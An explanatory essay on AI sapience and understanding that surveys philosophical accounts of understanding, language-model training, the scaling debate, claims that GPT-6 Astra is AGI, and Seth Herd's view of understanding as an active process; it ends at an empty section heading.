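# Sapience in AI: whether a system could reach human-level understanding from its own resources

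## What sapience, understanding and "its own resources" mean

Sapience is the capacity to understand, reason and judge, including about oneself. The word comes from the Latin *sapiens*, meaning wise, as does the name *Homo sapiens*. For most of history, humans were the only serious candidates for sapience. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write, program and solve mathematical problems well enough that researchers disagree about whether they understand any of it.

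Researchers also disagree about where further understanding could come from. Some expect it from larger training runs on human writing, some from systems that learn through their own experience, and some from systems that improve their own design. Others think all of these will fail. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from people using the same words for different things.

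### Sapience and sentience

People usually contrast sapience with sentience. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, defines sentience roughly as the capacity for phenomenal experience, such as feeling pain. It defines sapience as "a set of capacities associated with higher intelligence", such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. On the common view, a mouse is sentient but not sapient. No known animal is sapient without being sentient, but Bostrom and Yudkowsky think a machine might reason as a person does and feel nothing. They add that whether this is possible depends on unsettled questions in metaphysics.

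Everyday speech doesn't clearly distinguish sentience from sapience. Science fiction often uses "sentient" for a robot that talks, makes plans and has a sense of itself, which is closer to sapience. So when someone asks whether a chatbot is sentient, they may want to know whether it feels, whether it thinks, or whether it has a self. Specialists also use "sapience" in different ways. The philosopher Robert Brandom ties it to giving and asking for reasons, while the researcher Seth Herd ties it to an active kind of understanding, so how much agency the word implies depends on who is using it.

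Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat both sentience and sapience as grounds for moral status, meaning that a being counts for its own sake. On their account, a sentient AI system would have some moral status even without language, and hurting it would need a strong justification, just as hurting a mouse does. A system that also had the sapience of a normal adult would have full moral status. They leave open what people would owe to a sapient system that felt nothing. *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* (Ladak, 2023) discusses that question at length.

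Bostrom and Yudkowsky also propose a principle of "ontogeny non-discrimination", which holds that two beings that function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Most people already accept this about children conceived through in vitro fertilisation. The principle does allow that a creator may have special duties to its creation, as parents have to their own child. But under this principle, whether an AI system's understanding came from human books or its own discoveries would not settle how people ought to treat it. The source of its understanding matters to a different question, which is what machines can do and what they need from people to do it.

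### Three accounts of understanding

Sapience includes understanding, but there is "definitely no consensus" on what understanding is, the researcher Keyon Vafa said in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025). *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a 2022 survey that asked 480 language-processing researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". 51% agreed and 49% disagreed.

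Philosophers tend to start by distinguishing understanding from knowing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) points out that a person can know it is raining just by looking, while knowing almost nothing about why it rains or when it will stop. Understanding involves grasping connections between things, usually takes more work than knowing, and comes in degrees. Beyond that, accounts fall into roughly three families, although many philosophers draw on more than one.

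One family of theories treats understanding as an ability. A mechanic who understands engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. The philosopher Alison Hills gives an unusually exact version, summarised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*. To understand why something is so, a person must be able to follow someone else's explanation of it, explain it in their own words, draw the conclusion from the reason, supply the reason when given the conclusion, and do the last two for similar cases with different details. A student who had only memorised the right explanation would fail most of these tests. The view appeals to AI researchers because abilities can be tested. Christoph Kelp objects that an all-knowing being would seem to understand everything even if it were entirely passive, drawing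 no inferences and making no predictions. But this example persuades only someone who already believes that enough knowledge of facts amounts to understanding, which defenders of the ability view deny.

Other accounts define understanding by what is inside the system. Mitchell and Krakauer describe human understanding as based on concepts, meaning internal models of things, situations and oneself that include what causes what. A person with such a model can ask what would happen if something were different, and can act to find out. *Machine understanding*, a 2026 review by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, illustrates this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. The other computes *d* = ½*gt*², which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. But only the equation represents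 how distance depends on time, and the table has no entry for a time that nobody measured. The difficulty with these accounts is that a system might have an inner model but fail to use it correctly. If a brain scan showed that someone's neurons encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person misapplied it every time, few of us would say they understood it.

A third approach ties understanding to explanation. If a reliable source tells you that the moon's gravity causes the tides, you know the cause, but Duncan Pritchard argues that you would go on asking questions until you saw how the cause produces the effect. Kareem Khalifa treats knowing a good and correct explanation as the ideal, and holds that people understand more the closer they come to having the benefits of that knowledge. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, Strevens (2024) argues that one must also grasp the explanation.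 He explains grasping a property as, roughly, being able to recognise instances of it, so his account makes understanding depend partly on abilities. A language model can produce a textbook account of the tides, but on Strevens's view this doesn't settle whether it understands them, because it would also need to be able to recognise instances of the properties the account mentions.

Some people also require that anything that understands must have experiences. Cheryl Chen, who teaches philosophy at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette that genuine understanding takes being "embedded in the world in a way that ChatGPT is not". In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) imagine a chatbot that excels on every possible test, seemingly without any subjective experience, and find that different schools of AI research disagree on whether it understands. Anyone who requires experience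 will deny that such a machine is sapient, however well it performs, because they think sapience requires sentience.

### Why "AGI" names something else

When Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote, artificial general intelligence (AGI) was an emerging label for "real" AI. The term referred to breadth of ability, though it can sound like another name for a sapient machine. Deep Blue, the program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not play checkers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can learn to do both by watching them.

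The meaning of "AGI" has since drifted. OpenAI has suggested that AGI may have arrived or be close with its Astra model, released on September 3, 2026. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, published in *Scientific American* later that month, collects the reactions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, says many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or even consciousness. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived years ago with language models. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies adopted the term, denies that today's systems qualify. He argues that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet. It would have read far less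 than people have and would learn better.

These two hardly contradict each other. Agüera y Arcas is talking about how many different things a system can do, and Bach about how much material it takes to get there. Neither is quite the same as understanding. A system might understand thousands of subjects shallowly, or understand one deeply and be useless at the rest. An announcement that AGI has arrived therefore does little to settle the question of sapience, at least until whoever makes it explains what they tested.

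### How people train a language model

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) illustrates one common scheme, which splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". What the function computes depends on its weights, which are billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers. No engineer could set them by hand, so a training procedure does it.

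Most of the training happens in pretraining. The procedure repeatedly shows the model a stretch of text from a vast collection of web pages, books and other mostly human writing, and has it predict the next token. If the model gave the actual next token a probability *p*, the penalty is −ln *p*, which is about 0.7 when *p* is one half and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The procedure then works out which direction of change in each weight would have made the penalty smaller, and moves the weight slightly that way. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token to be predicted. Learning something about cooking or mathematics helps the model predict the next line of a recipe or a proof. The debate is about how much the model learns this way, and what kind of learning it is.

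A pretrained model continues text, so developers train it further to make it useful, first on examples of instructions followed well and then often with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model makes an attempt and something scores it. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely, without needing to show the model a correct answer.

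A verifier is the person or program that scores a model's outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people label outputs according to how well they match the behaviour the developers want. A program can compare the final number in a mathematics solution with an answer key, run tests on a piece of code, or check every step of a formal proof. Suppose a model writes sixteen solutions to one problem and the program passes three. Training then makes the reasoning in those three more likely and the reasoning in the others less likely. Broadly this kind of training produced the current "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. It also produced AlphaProof, a system for formal mathematics that Keller and Eisenmann report as having reached silver-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Program verifiers are cheap to run and can work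 continuously, but they check only what they were written to check. If a program checks only the final number, it will pass a muddled argument that reaches the right one.

Developers normally leave a model's weights fixed after training. In use, the model works from its weights and its context, which is the text it is given, including the conversation so far, any documents the user has pasted in, and instructions from the company that runs it. If you tell a chatbot that you are allergic to walnuts, it can use that fact for as long as the sentence stays in the context. Its weights don't change, so a new conversation starts without the fact unless other software adds it back.

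That other software is part of the harness, the program around a model that passes it information, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A typical harness runs a loop in which the model writes a command, the harness executes it and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. Because the notes accumulate, the combination can get better at a job over several days without any change to the model's weights. Whether that counts as the model learning depends on which system is meant. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying this: the "frozen" trained model, the model with tools and other live resources, or the whole arrangement, including anyone giving it hints.

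Whether a system understands something can depend on which resources count as its own. *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence* (2024) considers Bob, who drives safely with the help of a driving aid, and concludes that he does not understand safe driving in the way that someone who drives safely without the aid does. But we don't usually think a mathematician understands less because she works on paper. A notebook that a system fills for itself seems closer to the mathematician's paper, while hints that a person wrote for the task seem closer to Bob's aid.

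### Whose resources

The claim that a system reached understanding "from its own resources" is vague unless we specify which resources. All learning depends on four inputs: the knowledge the learner starts with or takes in, the tasks it works on, the feedback on how it did, and the learning method that turns feedback into improvement. Each can come from people, the environment, or the learner itself. The table below covers four cases. The second row refers to systems such as AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself.

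| Learner | Knowledge | Tasks | Feedback | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human child | Language, culture and schooling from people; much else from the child's own looking and handling | Some from parents and teachers, some from daily life, many from the child's own play | The physical world, other people, the child's own sense that something is off | A brain shaped by evolution; study habits partly from teachers |
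| Self-play game program | The rules from people; everything about good play from its own games | People choose the game; copies of the program supply the opponents | Win or loss under the rules that people coded | People |
| Pretrained language model | Almost entirely human writing | People choose the task of predicting text | The next token in what somebody wrote | People |
| Language model trained with a checking program | Human writing from pretraining, plus whatever its own successful attempts add | Mostly problems that people collected | A program that people wrote, often with an answer key | People |

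The self-play program is the most independent of the three machines in how it gains knowledge of good play. This is possible because the rules of a board game determine who won, instantly and without error, whereas most subjects have no comparable way to check results. The model with a checking program is only partly independent. It writes its own solutions and can learn from ones that no human wrote, but it could hardly have begun without pretraining, and people picked the problems and decided what counts as solving them.

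People supply the learning method in all three machine rows, and some proposals for self-improving AI aim to change that. But the child didn't design its learning method either. Its brain is a product of evolution, and even adults make only small changes to how they learn. Since no human designs their own way of learning, doing so can't be a condition for human-level understanding. It might be a condition for going far beyond the human level.

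The child's row is a stronger objection to defining "its own resources" as isolation from other people's work. Humans would fail that test, so it would be strange to hold machines to it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that a human child does not inherit its parents' acquired skills and knowledge, whereas a copy of an AI system would start with everything the original had. Children spend years learning a language they didn't invent and a culture that took thousands of years to build. Almost nobody works out arithmetic or the germ theory of disease unaided. Mitchell and Krakauer list language, social learning and culture among the things that may underpin human concepts, though researchers still argue about how much each contributes.

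Understanding is harder to take over from other people than knowledge is. The philosopher Myles Burnyeat held that a speaker who expresses knowledge can pass it on, while a speaker who expresses understanding may not give the listener any. Linda Zagzebski argues that people have to grasp a thing first-hand to understand it. Stephen Grimm thinks this overstates the difficulty. If I ask why you are late and you answer "traffic", I understand at once. But this works because I already have the concepts of traffic and delay, so the listener still contributes something. The fact that humans wrote a language model's training text is therefore weak evidence against its understanding, since medical students also learn from books other people wrote. The open question is whether training gets the model to do anything like what the students do with those books.

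Philosophers also disagree about whether the route to a correct grasp matters. Jonathan Kvanvig imagines a reader whose dyslexia happens to correct the many errors in a history book, and says this reader can come to understand the history. Pritchard replies that a grasp has to come about in the right kind of way, which rules out sheer luck. Neither requires the reader to have done the research personally.

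So "its own resources" has to be a matter of degree, which can differ for each input. A practical test is whether the system could keep learning if people stopped supplying one of the four inputs. A self-play program could keep improving at Go without people, up to the limit set by its method and hardware. Pretraining would run out of new material once it had used up the existing text. A model that learns from a checking program would finish its supply of problems and then need someone, or something, to set harder ones.

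## The view that larger-scale training produces understanding, or already has

The scaling hypothesis holds that AI systems can reach human-level understanding with larger models, more data and more computing power, without a fundamentally new method. In its simplest form, the hypothesis relies on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict human writing. People supply almost everything except the internal structure the model develops to predict well. Supporters think this structure can amount to understanding, and some say machines have already reached the human level.

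### Why predicting text might require understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, gave a well-known version of the argument in March 2023. In a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he described a detective novel with a complicated plot and many characters. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he will name the culprit. A model reading the book has to predict the next word, which is the name. The obvious way to do that is to follow the clues, which takes some grasp of who was where, who wanted what and who was lying. Sutskever concluded that the better a network predicts the next word, the more it understands.

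He also called text a "projection of the world". What people write depends on what has happened, what they want and what they believe. On his account, a network that accurately predicts an enormous amount of text therefore forms some representation of the process that produced it.

The argument has a mathematical side. Averaged over a text of *N* tokens, the penalty used in pretraining is the prediction loss:

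*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*(*xᵢ* | everything before *xᵢ*)

Here *xᵢ* is the actual token in position *i*, and *p* is the probability the model gave it. Over a large body of text, the loss has two parts. One is the unpredictability of the text itself, such as a novelist's choice of a character's name, which no model can remove. The other measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and it reaches zero only when the two match. So a model can lower its loss only by predicting more accurately what people write in each situation. A model that captured the facts and motives behind the writing would do this better than one that had only counted which words tend to follow others.

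Working out the crime in a detective novel lowers a model's average loss only slightly. Suppose the novel has ten suspects. A model that guesses evenly gives the culprit's name a probability of 0.1 and has a loss of 2.30 on that prediction. A model that has worked out the crime and gives the name a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11. Averaged over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that difference is only about 0.00002. Most of the early gains in training come from spelling, grammar and common phrases. Once a model has learned those, more of the remaining improvement comes from hard predictions like the culprit's name, which is why supporters of scaling care about small improvements in the loss.

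The argument's weak point is that training rewards a correct prediction however the model arrives at it. If the training text includes web pages that discuss the novel, the model can simply recall the culprit's name. It may also have learned that the culprit in such books is often a helpful minor character, which would let it do better than chance without following the clues. The argument shows that understanding would improve the model's predictions, but not that training will produce understanding when a simpler method works nearly as well.

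Experiments can test whether it does, and Sutskever cited an early one from OpenAI. Researchers there trained a small network only to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a neuron in it that corresponded to the review's sentiment. So in this case prediction did produce a representation of something behind the text, though a reviewer's mood is far simpler than a murder plot.

Another worry is that a system trained to predict people could at best match them. In an early interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever rejected this conclusion, though he conceded that it looks right on the surface. One reason to think he is right is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. A scientist who reports the result of a year-long experiment only has to write down what happened. A model that predicts the result from the first half of the paper has to get right something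 the scientist learned only by running the experiment. The prediction task can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote the text. There may still be a practical limit on what a model can learn from the task, because the text might not contain enough information to work out the answer.

### Scaling laws

The early papers on scaling, now mostly of historical interest, gave companies a way to plan around this argument. Huang recalled one from OpenAI that related a model's loss to the size of the model and of its training data. A typical scaling law has the form

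*L*(*C*) = *L*∞ + *aC*⁻ᵇ

where *C* is the amount of computation used in training and *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however much computation a company used. Researchers estimate *L*∞ and the constants *a* and *b* by training a series of smaller models and fitting a curve.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *L*∞ is 1.5, *b* is 0.1, and the current model has a loss of 2.5, which is 1.0 above the floor. Ten times as much computation multiplies that excess by 10⁻⁰·¹, or about 0.79, and brings the loss to 2.29. A hundred times as much brings it to 2.13, and a thousand times as much to 2.00. Halving the excess therefore takes about a thousand times as much computation, and halving it again takes another thousandfold increase.

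A company that trusts the scaling curve can forecast a model's loss before paying to train it. In Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a second interview from November 2025, Sutskever said that companies loved scaling because it was a very low-risk way to invest. Research is riskier because nobody can promise that a team will come up with something.

But the curve forecasts loss, and no term in its formula represents understanding. Supporters need the argument about prediction to link the two, and that argument doesn't establish how much understanding a given drop in loss produces. Particular abilities may improve smoothly, abruptly or hardly at all while the loss falls predictably.

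Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, also doubts the curve. R&D World quotes him as saying that scaling laws are only empirical observations, like Moore's law, the long-running trend of packing more transistors onto a chip, which eventually ended. In October 2025 he thought scaling had already begun to fade, and he cited Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as disappointments. He is right that nobody has derived these laws from first principles in a way that guarantees they will continue. This is a reason for caution about any forecast, but we can't predict from it when the trend will fail. Two disappointing products are also weak evidence about the trend, because the laws describe loss rather than how useful people find a product.

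### The claim that machines are already there

In February 2026, *Nature* published an invited comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They argue that current language models already have general intelligence, and several of the objections they answer are about understanding.

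They started from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, which quotes parts of the comment, they accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They think people can still recognise clear cases, such as humans.

Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists four things that the authors say general intelligence does not require. The first is perfection, since even specialists have gaps in their own fields. The second is mastery of every cognitive task, which no individual has. The third is working as a human mind does, because the brain is only one possible design. The fourth is superintelligence, meaning mental capacity beyond that of humans. All four points rest on the principle that a requirement is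 wrong if it would exclude ordinary people, or if it excludes machines only for being unlike people.

For the positive case, the authors rely on accumulated evidence and arrange it in three levels:

| Level | What it takes | Do current models meet it, according to the comment? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert level | Gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
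| Superhuman level | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs | Not required, since few humans meet it |

At the lowest level, Johnson mentions a March 2025 study from the same university in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The authors add that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. For example, we decide that a colleague understands her job without looking inside her head.

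Much of the comment answers objections. One is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it. According to the Czech news site EuroZprávy.cz, the authors reply that models solve new mathematical problems and apply what they have learned in one field to another. They also say that human intelligence might be a sophisticated way of extracting structure from data. They answer the objection that language models have no model of the world by saying that having one only requires the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. They respond to the complaint that models invent facts by pointing out that humans have false memories and often assert them confidently.

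Other objections are that models lack bodies and goals of their own. The authors reply that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it communicated by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's disability took nothing away from his intelligence. They grant that models don't form independent goals or start work unprompted, but argue that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked.

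Readers of Daily Nous, a news site for philosophers, found gaps in some of these replies. Daniel Story noted that some human tasks involve controlling a body, so the authors seem to relax their own definition when they set embodiment aside. Will Conner thought that people who ask for a body often mean that the system must receive feedback from its surroundings and adapt to it. Hawking received and adapted to such feedback all his life. Conner also pointed out that the oracle example doesn't address the view that general intelligence involves forming new goals in unfamiliar situations.

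The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that behaviour can't define intelligence, because an enormous look-up table could in principle give a suitable reply to anything anyone typed, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Behaviour might still be good evidence of intelligence, since such a table would be larger than the visible universe and nobody could build it. A model of limited size that answers a huge range of new questions must be using a more compact method than looking up replies.

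This answer doesn't refute Maudlin's second argument. In a grocery store, he said, a glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit was grown. If you learned that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, you would stop trusting a glance. Engineers have likewise trained language models to produce human-like text, so such text is weaker evidence of understanding when it comes from a model than when it comes from a person. The difference is larger for fluent small talk, which is easy to imitate, than for a correct solution to a previously unsolved problem, which the model couldn't have copied.

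Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature*, argued that we explain what people do by saying they are intelligent because we don't fully know how human minds work. But people designed language models to optimise token prediction, so we know how they work, and in his view that mechanism already explains their behaviour. He would accept that a system has artificial general intelligence only if there were evidence that its behaviour goes beyond what its known mechanism can explain.

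If understanding required behaviour that has no complete mechanical explanation, no physical system could understand anything. People would still understand things as well as they do now if neuroscientists one day traced every human thought to the firing of neurons. Knowing how engineers trained a model is also very different from knowing how it reaches a particular answer. Bergen told Johnson that researchers have built highly capable systems without understanding why they succeeded. Every language model predicts tokens, including those that can't add two numbers, so token prediction can hardly explain why one of them solves an olympiad problem.

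In a longer reply, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus say that the *Nature* comment changes the meaning of "general intelligence". In older definitions, the term meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. They doubt that scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, measure this. Companies have a commercial reason to train models on problems like those in the test, so a high score may be weak evidence of how well a model performs elsewhere.

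Quattrociocchi and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of the same news sources under the same conditions, and often reached the same verdict. But where the evidence was thin or conflicting, people frequently lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while models tended to give a confident classification. This is better evidence than a general warning about benchmarks, because it identifies a situation in which people and models gave matching answers but differed in judgement. It doesn't show that the difference is permanent, since later training might teach a model to hold back. The paper also cites studies that found small economic effects from AI, but these date from 2023 to 2025, before the most capable current models existed.

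### What Brockman and Huang said about GPT-6 Astra

Seven months after the *Nature* comment, two industry leaders made the claim about one product, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, reports that Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters "I think we're there" on the day of Astra's release, but left readers to decide for themselves. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. The definition doesn't specify which humans, at what tasks, or how to measure it. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports that Brockman later wrote of an "AGI era" that might have begun with this model, the previous one or the next one. If it doesn't matter which of the three was the first AGI, there can't be a test that it passed and an earlier model failed.

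Huang followed that weekend, announcing the arrival of AGI on the social network X and mentioning the 100,000 Nvidia chips used to train the model, according to Roytburg's *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026). Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026) notes that he gave no definition or further evidence. Earlier in 2026 he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, defining it modestly as an AI agent that could create a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

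Both men have a financial interest in the claim. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* notes that Huang's post also called for 400,000 of his company's chips to come online. Marcus called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". The financial interest doesn't make the claim false, but it means the announcements add nothing to whatever evidence Astra's results provide.

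### Doubts about more of the same

Sutskever, who had made the case for prediction, came to doubt that more pretraining would be enough. At a research conference in December 2024 he said that "Pre-training as we know it will end" (New Savanna, 2024). A year later he told Patel that the supply of data is clearly finite. He called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and said he didn't believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. By then he had left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which is betting on new research, so he too has a stake in the answer.

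Sutskever's main reason was that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". A fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of the data used in pretraining and knows much less than a model, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make. In his example, a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, and the model fixes it but introduces a second. When the programmer points this out, the model brings back the first. He had no settled explanation for how a system that does so well on hard tests could do this.

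The *Nature* comment answers the complaint about data by arguing that learning slowly doesn't make a learner less intelligent in the end, since a chess master who took ten years to reach mastery is as good as one who took a single year. This works only if the slow learner reaches the same level. Sutskever thinks models don't, because what they learn carries over less well to new situations than what people learn. If he is right, this weakness explains both the models' need for so much data and their strange mistakes.

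After the interview he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His position is therefore hard to refute with benchmark scores, which he expected to rise. Refuting it would take evidence about generalisation, such as a model that learned a new field from a handful of examples and then made odd mistakes in it no more often than a person would.

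Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who long led AI research at Meta, objects more to the kind of training data than to the amount. He holds that text captures little of the physical world, and that a system needs to learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data before it can reason and plan as people do. The *Nature* comment partly answers this objection by noting that models can predict physical events and help with engineering design, which suggests that they have working models of some physical principles. But questions in words mostly test what people have put into words, while LeCun is concerned with what people know about moving through a room or handling objects and have never needed to write down.

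Marcus's objection, which he has made since 1998, is that neural networks often have problems with things unlike those they were trained on. He wants hybrid systems that combine networks with explicit symbols and rules. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model a genuine advance and felt vindicated, because it wrote out compact symbolic descriptions of unfamiliar puzzle games while solving them. He said nobody yet knew how robust that ability was.

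The same observation could encourage someone who believes in scaling. If a trained network learned to write symbolic models without engineers building the symbols in, then training may be able to produce the hybrid Marcus wanted. Whether this happened is unknown, because OpenAI has said little about how Astra works.

### FrontierMath and the problem of credit

The most striking evidence against the sceptics' view comes from mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to test models. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) gives the best score when the benchmark launched in July 2025 as about 5%. OpenAI reports 98% for Astra, according to Expansión. Epoch removed or corrected faulty problems in between, so the two scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for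 most of a rise that large. On this benchmark, progress on hard reasoning did not fade after 2025.

Marcus had argued in August, when OpenAI announced Astra's first mathematical results, that success in mathematics need not carry over to other subjects. In *OpenAI's amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he wrote that mathematics is a special case because software can verify results and developers can easily generate huge numbers of problems with known answers. Neither is true of a military strategy. His colleague Ernie Davis added that OpenAI had announced ten solved conjectures without saying how many the system had attempted, which left its success rate unknown. Davis's objection doesn't apply to FrontierMath, which has a fixed number of problems, but Marcus's point about verification does.

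Astra's score would support the scaling hypothesis in its simplest form only if the score came from better prediction of text, but recent models combine at least four things: pretraining, reinforcement learning, long chains of written reasoning, and tools such as a calculator or a programming environment. The harness also affects results. On one set of puzzle games, the same Astra model scored 63% with one harness and 99% with another.

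Sutskever told Patel in 2025 that, from what people were saying online, companies already used more computation for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. He said that teams build new training environments, and he suspected that they take inspiration from the benchmarks they want the model to do well on. He compared the resulting models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for only 100 hours and also does well, and most people would expect the second student to have the better career. If models resemble the first student, their high scores reflect the tasks and feedback that people supplied more than any general understanding from pretraining.

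Brockman said in the spring of 2026 that a model with better pretraining makes fewer mistakes when it tries out ideas, so it learns faster in the later stages of training. This supports the case for scaling, because reinforcement learning can reward a correct solution only if the model sometimes produces one. It also means that gains made after pretraining can't be credited to the later stages alone.

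Suppose a company builds four versions of a model, using a small or large pretraining run, with or without reinforcement learning afterwards. On a mathematics test, the models without reinforcement learning score 5% after the small run and 15% after the large one. With reinforcement learning, they score 20% and 70%. Extra pretraining alone adds 10 points, and reinforcement learning alone adds 15. The remaining 40 points of the 65-point gain appear only when the company does both.

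Nobody has published a comparison of this kind for Astra. Marcus complained that neither OpenAI's announcement nor the 249-page mathematics article that came with it explained how the system had produced its proofs. OpenAI could partly answer this by testing the pretrained model on FrontierMath before any of the later stages, and by training versions that differ only in the size of the pretraining run. Until someone does that, Astra's 98% shows what the whole combination can do on problems with checkable answers, but not how far prediction alone would have got.

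## The view that understanding is an activity a system must learn to carry out

Seth Herd, who spent about 23 years modelling human thought with neural networks before turning to AI safety, sees understanding as something a system does. Under the scaling hypothesis, by contrast, it is something a network has or lacks once training ends. In *Sapience, understanding, and “AGI”* (2023), Herd argues that understanding a concept means testing how well it fits with everything else one believes and repairing whatever doesn't fit. Using a word correctly may be evidence of understanding, but he thinks people usually mean more than that by "understanding". When he wrote the essay, he thought language models lacked this active kind of understanding, however effectively they used concepts.

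### The platypus example

Herd asks the reader to imagine having just heard a description of the platypus and asking themselves whether they understand what sort of animal it is. They might ask because they are curious, want to show that they followed the description, or want to hunt a platypus. The reason for asking determines how much understanding is enough.

You then picture a platypus doing the things you care about, and find gaps in what you know, such as whether the animal is extinct and how big it is. You can fill some gaps by guessing, since webbed feet suggest that it swims. You then compare the picture with your other beliefs. If you imagined a giant, you may find it odd that you had never heard of a giant poisonous swimming animal. You may also notice that furry animals don't usually lay eggs. So you ask questions, look for more information, or change an assumption, such as the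 animal's size, and try the simulation again.

Alison Hills's account, described earlier, lists what people can do once they understand an explanation. Herd adds an account of how they reach that understanding and how they notice when they haven't.

Checking a concept against existing beliefs can also lead a learner to reject something true. When the English naturalist George Shaw described a platypus specimen in 1799, he suspected a hoax because the animal clashed so badly with what he knew. More specimens settled the question, which thinking harder wouldn't have done. The check shows a learner what to investigate, but the learner may still need feedback from the world.

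### From testing concepts to sapience

Herd connects this process to sapience in several steps. He argues for the early ones, but the later ones are largely conjecture.

| Claim | Support | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding is an active process | What people do when they ask themselves whether they understand something | Argued |
| The process involves agency | People test their understanding for a purpose, which sets the standard | Argued, for a weak sense of agency |
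| It makes self-awareness possible | The same tests work on any subject, including one's own thinking and situation | Partly argued |
| It lets a system teach itself anything | A system that can find gaps in its knowledge can work to fill them | Mostly conjecture |
| Developers could easily add it to language models | The models can already describe simulations and judge whether statements are consistent | Conjecture |
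| Adding it would cause a jump in capability | It probably helped humans pull far ahead of their immediate ancestors | Conjecture |

Agency here means only that the system pursues the goal of understanding something better. Even a program that checks its answers because a person told it to has that goal. Herd is mainly worried about AI systems with goals of their own, and it takes a further argument to show that agency in this sense leads to such goals.

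The step to self-awareness also has a gap. Just as you need information about platypuses to test your idea of a platypus, you need information about your own thinking to test your idea of it. People often lack that information. For example, most of us recognise a friend's face instantly but have no idea how we do it.

A system with a general method for finding gaps in its understanding may not be able to fill them. A medical researcher may know exactly what she doesn't understand about a drug and still need a clinical trial to find out.

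Herd says he is uncertain about the last two steps. He suggested that a fixed script of prompts could organise a model's existing abilities into active understanding. He thought GPT-4 might be too weak for this, but GPT-5 or GPT-6 might manage it with better memory and other additions. He argues for a jump by analogy with human evolution, and whether AI development would repeat that history depends on how fast systems could improve themselves.

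### Deutsch on explanation

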